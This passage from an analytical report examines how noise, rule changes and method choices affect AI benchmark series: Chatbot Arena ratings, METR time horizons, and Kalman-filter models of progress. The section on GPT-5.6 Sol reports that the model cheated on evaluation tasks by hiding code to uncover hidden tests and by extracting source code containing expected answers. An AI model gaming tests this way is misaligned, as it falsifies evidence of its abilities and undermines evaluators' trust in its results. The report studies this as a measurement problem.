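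In a third experiment, Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training on Arena data. Developers whose models appear often can collect more user prompts, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The researchers trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from the Arena. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%, a total gain of about 200 points on the rating scale. On MMLU, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

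### The operators' reply

Arena, as the operators now call themselves, published a reply that disputed six of the paper's claims. It also clarified how often models appear in contests, which is the last row here:

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Fully open-source models received about 9% of the data | Open models received 40.9%, because the calculation left out open-weight models such as Llama |
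| Rules on private testing | The policy was unstated | The policy had been public since 1 March 2024 |
| Equal treatment | A few large developers benefited | Any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere had tested nine that year |
| Gain from many variants | 100 points or more | About 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, then falling towards zero |
| Identical copies | Noticeably different ratings | The confidence intervals overlap |
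| Training on Arena data | A relative gain of 112% | The test used an AI judge and 500 fixed prompts, not human votes |
| How often models appear | Developers' top models reached up to 34% of a day's contests, others as little as 3.3% | The best models appear more often to give users a better experience |

The reply added that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. It also announced that the policy would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants and that the leaderboard would mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the chosen model's score would be provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

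Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The paper's current version counts open-weight models separately, at 29.7%, and adding the 8.9% for fully open-source models brings the total close to Arena's. The promise to state the policy's rule explicitly suggests that the earlier wording left it unclear, even if the policy was public. The paper doesn't show that the operators refused any developer who asked to test several variants, though it found no private tests by academic laboratories.

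Arena was right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since their intervals extend roughly 20 points either side. But the same noise raises a developer's score if it publishes only its best result. With these two copies, it would publish 1,069, about 8 points above their average.

For anyone building a series, the most important dispute is over how much testing many variants raises a score. The operators objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the original simulation drew ratings from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread instead of simulating votes. Singh and colleagues' current text describes simulated contests fitted with the Bradley-Terry model and puts the gain at 50 points, although a summary box still gives about 100 points from 10 variants.

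The expected-maximum formula from the previous section reconciles the two numbers. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high, close to Arena's 11. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Most of that spread must come from real differences between the variants, which more votes don't remove. The operators' note makes this distinction and treats the real differences as harmless.

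Arena is therefore probably right that luck adds little to a model's score once the model has thousands of votes. But at the minimum of 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good variants would still score about 20 points too high. New votes reduce this error gradually. If a model enters with 3,000 votes that put it 11 points too high, another 3,000 reduce the error to about 5.5.

But real differences between variants also matter for a series. A developer that starts choosing the variant Arena voters like most out of 20 will get a one-time gain in points, even if its models are improving no faster than before. Whether this gain counts as progress depends on why voters prefer that variant.

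### Style control

One possible reason is style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the way models write from what they write. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the leaderboard, is the original version of the post. Their method, style control, adds terms to the regression behind the ratings:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × style difference

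Here strength is on a logarithmic scale. The style differences cover the length of the answers and the numbers of headings, lists and passages in bold, each with its own coefficient γ. For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens have a length difference of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens have a difference of 0.33. The regression then estimates how much voters favour longer or more heavily formatted answers in general, and estimates each model's strength with that preference removed.

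When Chatbot Arena controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Response length had by far the largest effect of the style factors.

Arena later also adjusted its ratings for the number of emojis in an answer and for its tone, which an AI model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which would correspond to a 100-point lead if the answers differed in nothing else.

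Ratings corrected for style have their own error because style and substance are related. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. If thorough models write longer answers, style control removes some of their real advantage along with the effect of padding. Neither the plain nor the corrected rating measures substance alone. Telling how much of the effect is style would require an experiment that varied length at random, and Li and colleagues said they intended to run such trials.

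### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, an experimental version of one of its models, Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* explains that this version was optimised for conversation and differed from the one people could download. The leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of its contests for public inspection and added the public version to the leaderboard.

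Meta's announcement, which Willison also reproduced, had given the rating of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". This disclosed that the versions differed, but a reader could easily miss it. By 12 April, the public Maverick ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025), though many of the gaps between neighbouring models were small.

Other tests didn't show a jump either. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives the public model a score of 132 on its capabilities index, 15th among the 101 models tracked at the time. Testing the downloadable model exposed the problem. Extra votes would not have done so, because the experimental version did win its contests.

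### New rules and a new name

The leaderboard moved to its own website, as LMArena, in September 2024. LMArena announced $150 million of investment in January 2026, and by March it had moved to arena.ai and was using the name Arena. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a series of changes that can affect ratings:

| Date | Change | Likely effect on a series |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Stricter removal of repeated prompts (about 10% of votes) and of attempts to make models reveal their names | Gaps change for models that did well on those prompts |
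| July 2025 | Contests between frequently paired models count for less | Wider intervals and more ties |
| September 2025 | Votes from users with anomalous voting patterns no longer count | Gaps stretch if those votes were random |
| September 2025 | Scores from private testing are marked "preliminary" | Readers can see which scores may still fall |
| January 2026 | More consistent filtering of all votes | Small changes in rank, larger ones for models with few votes |
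| May 2026 | Votes from some ordinary chat sessions now count | Longer and harder prompts, more votes |

Arena made two corrections with the May 2026 change. Voters in these sessions favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the conversation, so Arena added a regression term for each bias, as it had for style. It also began to add votes collected since March, so ratings for models already on the leaderboard could shift without any new contests.

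Arena sometimes excludes data it has already collected, which can change a model's score. In September 2025, many visitors came to try Google's image generator and filled the leaderboard for reading images with requests to create images. Arena then filtered out those requests. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, even though the model had been listed since June.

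A forecaster can build a series from the ratings as first published or from today's leaderboard. The published ratings show what people knew at the time, but they mix several methods, and a change of method can look like a jump between two models. Today's leaderboard applies one method to all the votes, but the votes on older models were cast on older prompts and against weaker opponents. A jump that appears in only one of the two series probably comes from the method.

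Commercial rivals have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a preference leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, since users may prefer an answer just because it arrives sooner. Arena has also moved beyond votes with Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, which scores how models perform when people use them for longer tasks. One of its measures counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so making fewer mistakes did not raise a model's score. Arena changed the measure in September because it had been hiding the fact that the newest models need fewer corrections.

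### What a jump in the ratings can show

If a new model enters 50 points above the previous leader and each has 3,000 votes, the standard error of the gap is about 9 points, so chance variation in the votes can't plausibly explain the lead. Choosing the luckiest of 50 variants would add only about 11 points by Arena's estimate. Voters almost certainly prefer the version of the new model they tested, on the prompts they wrote.

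An Arena rating doesn't show why voters prefer a model. A forecaster can check whether a new model's lead over earlier ones survives style control, whether it holds on votes cast after release, and whether the public version is the one voters rated. If the lead shrinks from 50 points to 10 under style control, most of the jump came with a change in how the model writes. If the lead survives and the model also moves ahead on tests with fixed answers, a real gain in ability is the better explanation.

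A flat series is weak evidence that models have not improved. Arena's category of expert-level prompts, introduced in November 2025, contains only 5.5% of all prompts. If a new model beat the old leader 76% of the time on those prompts (a 200-point lead) and tied with it on the rest, its overall rating would be only about 10 points higher, which is less than the margin of error after 3,000 votes.

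## How much of the time-horizon record is measurement error?

Chatbot Arena votes depend on who votes and what they ask. METR's time horizons come from a fixed set of automatically scored tasks and use an easily understood unit, the time a skilled person needs to do the work. METR also publishes its results and analysis code, so outsiders as well as its own staff have been able to check how much of the series comes from the models and how much from the measurement.

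### From pass and fail to hours

METR gives each agent a suite of software, machine-learning and security tasks, usually with six to eight attempts at each, and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For the original suite, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected more than 800 timed attempts by professionals. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (an average on a logarithmic scale), or an expert's estimate if METR has no successful time. METR then fits a logistic curve for each model:

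probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task length, and h and β are the fitted parameters. This resembles the two-parameter model of item response theory, except that the slope belongs to the AI model and a task's difficulty comes from human working time instead of the test results.

When t = h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For any other success rate p, we solve the equation for t:

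p horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so with β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. This is about the ratio METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That tenfold gap means β is about 0.6, so the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer.

The current suite has 228 tasks, ranging from about a second to 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. As with the LeetCode problems, repeating runs on the same task adds little information. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the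 estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. METR estimates it by resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its data thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. The resulting intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. But much of this error cancels when we compare models on the same tasks, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon.

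### What a new set of tasks changed

METR (2026) tested how much the errors cancel, in effect, when it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and it moved to different testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. We can convert the horizons to doublings to see what this did to the steps between models:

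| Step | Old suite (doublings) | New suite (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.07 | 0.58 |

The step to Opus 4.5 is the largest of the three on the old suite and the smallest on the new one. None of the models changed, but a forecaster looking for a jump would have picked a different model on each suite.

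Changing the software had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. But METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, and each model's horizon was nearly the same with either one. METR attributes most of the revisions to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

METR's new task suite changed the estimated trend less than it changed the steps between models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept the old values for the earliest models. The estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration depends on the choice of suite.

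### A mistake in the curve fit

In March 2026, a METR research note examined the other choices behind the horizons. It used Opus 4.6 as its main example because that model's horizon was closest to the end of the suite, where the data constrain the curve least.

The note first describes a mistake that METR had just corrected. The fitting program was meant to find the values of h and β that made the observed results most probable, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². This common technique, called regularisation, pulled β towards zero and made every curve too flat.

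Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's 50% horizon, so the data determine only the upper part of the curve, and a small error in the slope β causes a large error in the horizon. Suppose we know that a model succeeds on 80% of 70-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is 8.5 hours if β = 0.7 and 11.8 hours if β = 0.6.

Correcting the mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. Aigazine reported that METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes.

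### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

The logistic curve is also a choice. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. The fit penalises each result by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave it, so a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% gets a penalty of 6.9, ten times the penalty when the predicted rate is 50%. A few failures on trivial tasks are enough to flatten the whole curve.

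As a demonstration, METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The edited results are strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The note tests eleven alternatives, including a curve that never rises above 99.5%, the Weibull curve that Hamilton fitted, and simple rolling averages of the success rate. The resulting horizons for Opus 4.6 vary by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. The note compares the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicts best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

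### Four public tasks and five hours

About 15% of the tasks are public, so models could have seen them in training. Without those tasks, the 50% horizons of most models change by at most 10%, but Opus 4.6's drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems. The suite includes five RE-Bench tasks, all of them public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve optimising a program or model, so this is probably a real strength. But the suite has so few long tasks that four results can move the headline time horizon by several hours.

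### Errors-in-variables

The human times, which this report has so far treated as exact, contain large errors. METR measured these errors by comparing the times of different people on the same task, and experts' estimates with the times that people later took. On a natural-log scale, the error has a standard deviation of 0.78 for a single timed person and 1.05 for an estimate, so 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of about four. Averaging the times of four people halves the standard deviation for timings to 0.39.

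In the curve fit, human time is the explanatory variable. Errors in an explanatory variable don't simply average out as errors in the results do. They bias the curve, a problem that statisticians call errors-in-variables. Suppose the true log lengths of the tasks are normally distributed with standard deviation S, and the errors are independent with standard deviation u. The share of the variation in recorded lengths that is real is

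r = S² / (S² + u²)

In an ordinary straight-line regression, the measured slope is r times the true one. The same flattening happens to the logistic curve, and it moves the 50% horizon away from the average task length:

log(measured horizon / average length) = log(true horizon / average length) / r

Suppose a hypothetical suite has an average task length of one hour and S = 2, and one person has timed each task, so that u = 0.78 and r = 0.87. A model with a true horizon of one hour is measured correctly, but a true horizon of 8 hours is measured as 11 hours, and one of 15 minutes as 12 minutes. Progress from the weakest of these models to the strongest, measured in doublings, therefore looks about 15% faster than it was.

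The longest recorded times tend to be too long. A task that an expert estimates at 20 hours probably takes about 10.5, because the suite has many more shorter tasks that could be overestimated at 20 hours than longer tasks that could be underestimated at 20 hours. A model that solves the task still gets credit for 20 hours of work.

In METR's real suite, the effect is concentrated among the longest tasks. People have timed most of the short tasks, but 26 of the 31 long ones have only estimated times. A rising trend can therefore appear to steepen just as models reach the tasks with estimated times.

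### Adding noise to remove it

Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but we can add more and see what happens. That is the idea of SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. METR applied it in four steps:

1. Create 200 copies of the data with extra random errors in the task lengths, whose variance is λ times that of the errors already there.
2. Fit the curve to every copy and record the horizon.
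3. Repeat for several values of λ, and fit the formula horizon(λ) = horizon(0) × exp(bλ).
4. Set λ = −1, which corresponds to removing all the error.

For Opus 4.6, the correction gives a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the uncorrected value. The formula then implies that b is about 0.45, so doubling the error variance would raise the horizon by an average of 57%, to nearly 19 hours. The correction assumes that the same curve continues backwards into a region with no data.

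METR warns against relying on this number. When it added as much error as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. METR can't rule out a true correction anywhere from 0% to 60%. As a cruder check, it capped every task length at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%. For models before Opus 4.5, the SIMEX correction to the 50% horizon was small, but the 80% horizons were consistently too low.

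Here are the main values for Opus 4.6 together:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First published value | about 14.5 h |
| Regularisation corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| SIMEX, all tasks | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| SIMEX, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min |

The original interval of 6 to 98 hours contains all of these except the last. Most of the alternatives lower the horizon, so the published value is more likely to be too high than too low. The corrections overlap, so we can't multiply them together. For example, removing the errors in human times lowers the horizon by 36% on the full suite and by 26% on the private tasks, but hardly changes it when all the models share a slope.

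### Is a task ten times as long equally harder at any length?

METR's curve also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape from data on 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

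Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's on all twelve measures they tried. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original intervals. The scale may produce most of an apparent jump across this range, which includes the step from GPT-4o to its successors.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, so METR's series may be a better record of ability than of task length. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again on tasks longer than 30 hours, and a straight-line fit would miss that change.

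### Four trajectories that fit equally well

A LessWrong post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the same data with a Bayesian model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. It compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time. They described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts for when the 50% horizon would reach a month or 125 years of work:

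| Shape of growth in ability | One month (average forecast) | 125 years (average forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, with a constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, with ever faster doubling | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

A METR researcher replied that the horizons go back to 2019 and that some of the four shapes would fit the early models badly. The author added the older data, and all four still fitted about equally well. The author acknowledged that the forecasts are too confident because the model treats the human completion times as exact. Assuming a constant doubling time, the estimate was 4.3 months, close to METR's own.

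Whether a large step counts as a jump depends on the shape assumed for the trend. A step that would be surprising on a straight line is partly expected if doubling times are shrinking.

The post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. An 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. The typical version is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal version is the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. Suppose half the tasks of some length are 2 logits easier than average and half are 2 logits harder. A model that would solve an average task 80% of the time solves 97% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. A model that would solve an average task 50% of the time solves 88% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones,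 which is still 50% overall. The two definitions therefore give the same horizon at 50% but different horizons at 80%.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post's marginal 80% horizon was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. But the METR researcher pointed out that METR fits its curve to all attempts on all tasks, easy and hard, so its horizons are already close to the marginal version. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post's model had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The post's author withdrew the statement that METR computes the typical version but did not accept that it computes the marginal one.

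One of the methods in METR's March note is a more direct check. It averages the success rates on tasks of similar length, without assuming a logistic curve. This gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, nearly the same as the logistic estimate. The claim of a tenfold error therefore looks wrong, at least for this suite.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule mattered far more than the choice of curve. METR (2026) found in June that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

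| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Left out of the data | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Counts as success | over 270 h | |

The highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 24 times the lowest, depending on how cheating runs are treated. The model's horizon could be slightly below the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 or more than four doublings above it. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that determine the horizon, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

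METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the difference between models may come from the harness.

### A longer suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the series and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

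METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to the rest of the title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at work that requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful.

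Longer tasks make longer time horizons measurable, but they are harder to time. If most of their lengths are again estimates, the errors-in-variables bias will return at the new upper end of the scale. Changing the suite also creates another break in the series, as it did in January.

### Which findings survive

Measurement error has little effect on the long-term trend. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, so the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 represent more than 14 doublings. Using the private-task value instead removes about 0.7 of a doubling, or 5% of the total. An error that multiplied every horizon by ten would leave the doubling time unchanged, but at 131 days per doubling, each milestone would arrive about 14 months later than forecast. Poleg's dashboard *Old/New*, which uses METR's results for 26 models, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 since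 2023. Both are close to the January values, which predate the regularisation fix and the later models.

Those figures describe progress on METR's tasks, and everyday work can be much harder. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for internal work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

The evidence for faster growth since 2024 is weaker, because the estimate shifted by about a fifth when the tasks changed and the newest horizons are the most likely to be too high. The data also can't show whether growth is exponential or faster.

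The gain from one model to the next is the least secure part of the record. METR's corrected horizons for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are 293 and 719 minutes, a gain of 1.3 doublings. Anthropic released the models about ten weeks apart, and the trend since 2023 would predict a little under 0.6 doublings in that time. If using only the private tasks changes the horizon of Opus 4.5 by no more than 10%, as it does for most models, the gain on those tasks is between 0.4 and 0.7 doublings, which is in line with the trend. The rest of the gain reflects a sharp improvement on a handful of optimisation tasks, which may well be real but is much narrower than a jump in general ability.

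Opus 4.6's time horizon on the January suite is less than half a doubling below METR's 16-hour limit, so the suite could not have shown whether a jump took place in the following months.

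## Can a statistical model separate noise from trend?

Repeated runs, comparisons between versions of a test, and SIMEX all need extra data or some outside estimate of the error. A state-space model tries to separate error from progress by using the order of the scores. It has one equation for how ability moves from release to release and another for how a score measures it:

ability = previous ability + drift + random change

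score = ability + random error

The drift, d, is the average gain per release. The random change, with variance q, represents variation in progress between releases, and the random error has variance r. The model assumes that scores rise linearly with ability, so it suits an index or logits better than raw percentages.

A high score looks the same whether it comes from a random change in ability or a measurement error, but only a change in ability carries over to later releases (see the first section).

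### A false jump tends to reverse

Subtracting each score from the next gives

increment = d + random change + current error − previous error

Each error appears in two neighbouring increments with opposite signs. If the errors and changes are independent, each increment has variance q + 2r, and two neighbouring increments have covariance −r. Dividing the second by the first gives the lag-one correlation, which is the correlation between each increment and the next:

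lag-one correlation = −r / (q + 2r)

The correlation between consecutive score changes is 0 when the scores contain no error and −0.5 when error is the only source of variation. On the hypothetical benchmark from the first section, the error variance r is 2.25 and the variance of ability gains q is 0, so the correlation is −0.5. If ability gains varied with a standard deviation of 3 points (q = 9), it would be −0.17.

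The correlation also gives the fraction of a deviation from trend that the next increment will reverse on average. If r is 2.25 and q is 1, and an increment is 6 points above the trend, the next one will be about 2.5 points below it on average. If the jump was entirely real, the next increment will match the trend on average.

In principle, a forecaster could estimate both variances from the increments, since r is minus their lag-one covariance and q is their variance plus twice that covariance. But short series give poor estimates. The five increments in the first section's worked example have a lag-one correlation of −0.79, which is outside the possible range and implies a negative q. With n increments, the standard error of an estimated correlation is about 1/√n, or 0.29 for the 12 steps between records on Epoch AI's index. It would take about 100 increments to tell a correlation of −0.2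 from zero. It is better to measure r separately, by running the same model several times, and use the series only to estimate q.

### One update, step by step

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates ability from such a model one score at a time. It starts with a prediction and moves part of the way towards the new score:

gain = prediction variance / (prediction variance + error variance)

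estimate = prediction + gain × (score − prediction)

Suppose the filter predicts an ability of 150 with a variance of 4, and the new model scores 158:

| Error variance | Gain | Estimated ability | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 154 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 156.4 | 0.8 |

With an error variance of 4, the score and the prediction are equally reliable, so the estimate lies halfway between them. Averaging four runs of the test would cut the error variance to 1 if the errors were independent, and an average of 158 would then raise the estimate by 2.4 points more than a single score of 158 does.

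To predict the ability of the next release, the filter adds the drift to its current estimate and q to that estimate's variance. If the gap between releases is twice as long as usual, the filter doubles both amounts. It can therefore handle irregular release dates, as long as ability grows with time and not with the number of releases.

### Why the filter blunts a real jump

If q is 2 and r is 4, the prediction variance settles at 4 and the gain at 0.5. The filter then closes half of any gap with each new score. Here is how it responds to a real jump of 8 points and to a lucky score, with no drift and no other noise:

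| Release | Score after a real jump | Estimate | Score after a lucky run | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 158 | 154 | 158 | 154 |
| 2 | 158 | 156 | 150 | 152 |
| 3 | 158 | 157 | 150 | 151 |
| 4 | 158 | 157.5 | 150 | 150.5 |

The two cases are identical at release 1. By release 4 the filter's estimate is close to the correct value in both, but the filter has spread a single jump of 8 points into gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5.

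A related procedure, the smoother, re-estimates every past ability using later scores as well as earlier ones. In the middle of a long series, it would still spread this jump over several releases before and after the real date, with no increment larger than 2.7 points. A forecaster who fitted a distribution to the smoothed increments would therefore find no jump.

*SynForecast* (2026) tested forecasting software on such a shift, using 300 artificial monthly series of 144 observations each, with the level raised or lowered at a chosen point by three times the typical standard deviation. AutoETS, a form of exponential smoothing closely related to the Kalman filter, had only slightly larger forecast errors when the shift was six or more observations in the past. At six observations, it did much better than a neural network that used only the last 18. But a developer that advances every three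 months needs a year and a half to produce six observations.

### Making room for jumps

The filter understates jumps because it assumes that all changes in ability come from one normal distribution. A jump term relaxes this assumption, for example by letting one release in fifty bring an extra change, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The filter can then compare explanations of the score of 158 with and without a jump.

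If the error variance is 4, the score is about 11 times as probable with a jump as without one. Only one release in fifty has a jump, so the score raises the probability of a jump from 2% to 18%, and the estimated ability is 154.7. If the error variance is 1, the score is about 97 times as probable with a jump as without one, the probability of a jump rises to 66%, and the estimate is 157.4. The same score is therefore much stronger evidence of a jump when the measurement is more precise.

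When the error variance is 4, a second score of 158 at the next release raises the probability of a jump at the first release from 18% to 35%, while a return to 150 lowers it to 3%. The second 158 doesn't raise the probability further because a few ordinary gains in a row could also have produced two scores of 158.

A forecaster can also draw the random changes from a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t. The filter then shrinks small surprises about as much as before but attributes most of a very large surprise to ability. This works well only if errors have thinner tails than progress does. But a faulty server, leaked answers or a model that cheats can also produce extreme errors. If both distributions have heavy tails, a single extreme score remains ambiguous, and the estimate depends mostly on which tail the forecaster assumed to be heavier.

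The shape of the data's tail is also hard to establish. Ho and colleagues tested whether the leftover variation in their data was normally distributed. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not reject normality (p ≈ 0.81), but three other tests did. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is weak at detecting unusual tails, so its result does little to rule out the tail behavior that matters for studying jumps.

### No published fits to benchmark series

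State-space models are standard tools in other fields. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, describes a Bayesian version that splits a series into a level, a trend, seasonal effects and the influence of other variables, and lists uses in economics, finance and tourism. But no one appears to have published a state-space model fitted to an AI benchmark series.

The closest existing analysis is the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. It estimates task difficulty, model ability and the trend together, so uncertainty about each model's ability carries over into the trend. METR instead estimates each model's time horizon first and then fits a line through the results.

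The reanalysis gives each AI model a random departure from a trend that depends on release date, and the departure doesn't carry over to the next model. Even after a release far above the trend, the forecast for the next one is therefore close to the trend. In the state-space model, the next release would start from the new level. Real developers probably fall in between, since some advances carry over and others are specific to one model. The forecaster's choice of assumption determines whether a surprisingly good release should raise the forecast for the next one.

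### Errors that several scores share

The filter assumes that errors are independent, but models tested on the same tasks in the same harness have partly shared errors. Suppose the error variance of 4 in the Kalman example is 2 from the harness and 2 from random variation between runs. Averaging four runs reduces the total to 2.5, not 1, so the correct estimate after an average score of 158 is 154.9. Assuming independent errors would give 156.4.

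Shared error can also make a filter too cautious. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. If a forecaster treated this error as independent, the filter would attribute most of any surprise to noise unless real gains varied by more than about 0.6 doublings per release. But models tested on the same tasks share much of this error, as the previous section explained. A better approach would be to resample METR's tasks, refit all the models together each time, and give the filter the resulting correlations between the models' errors.

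The problem extends beyond METR's own series. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems and found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that the evidence is as concentrated as if it were split equally among about 1.85 sources, and warns that results from one set of tasks don't count as independent replications.

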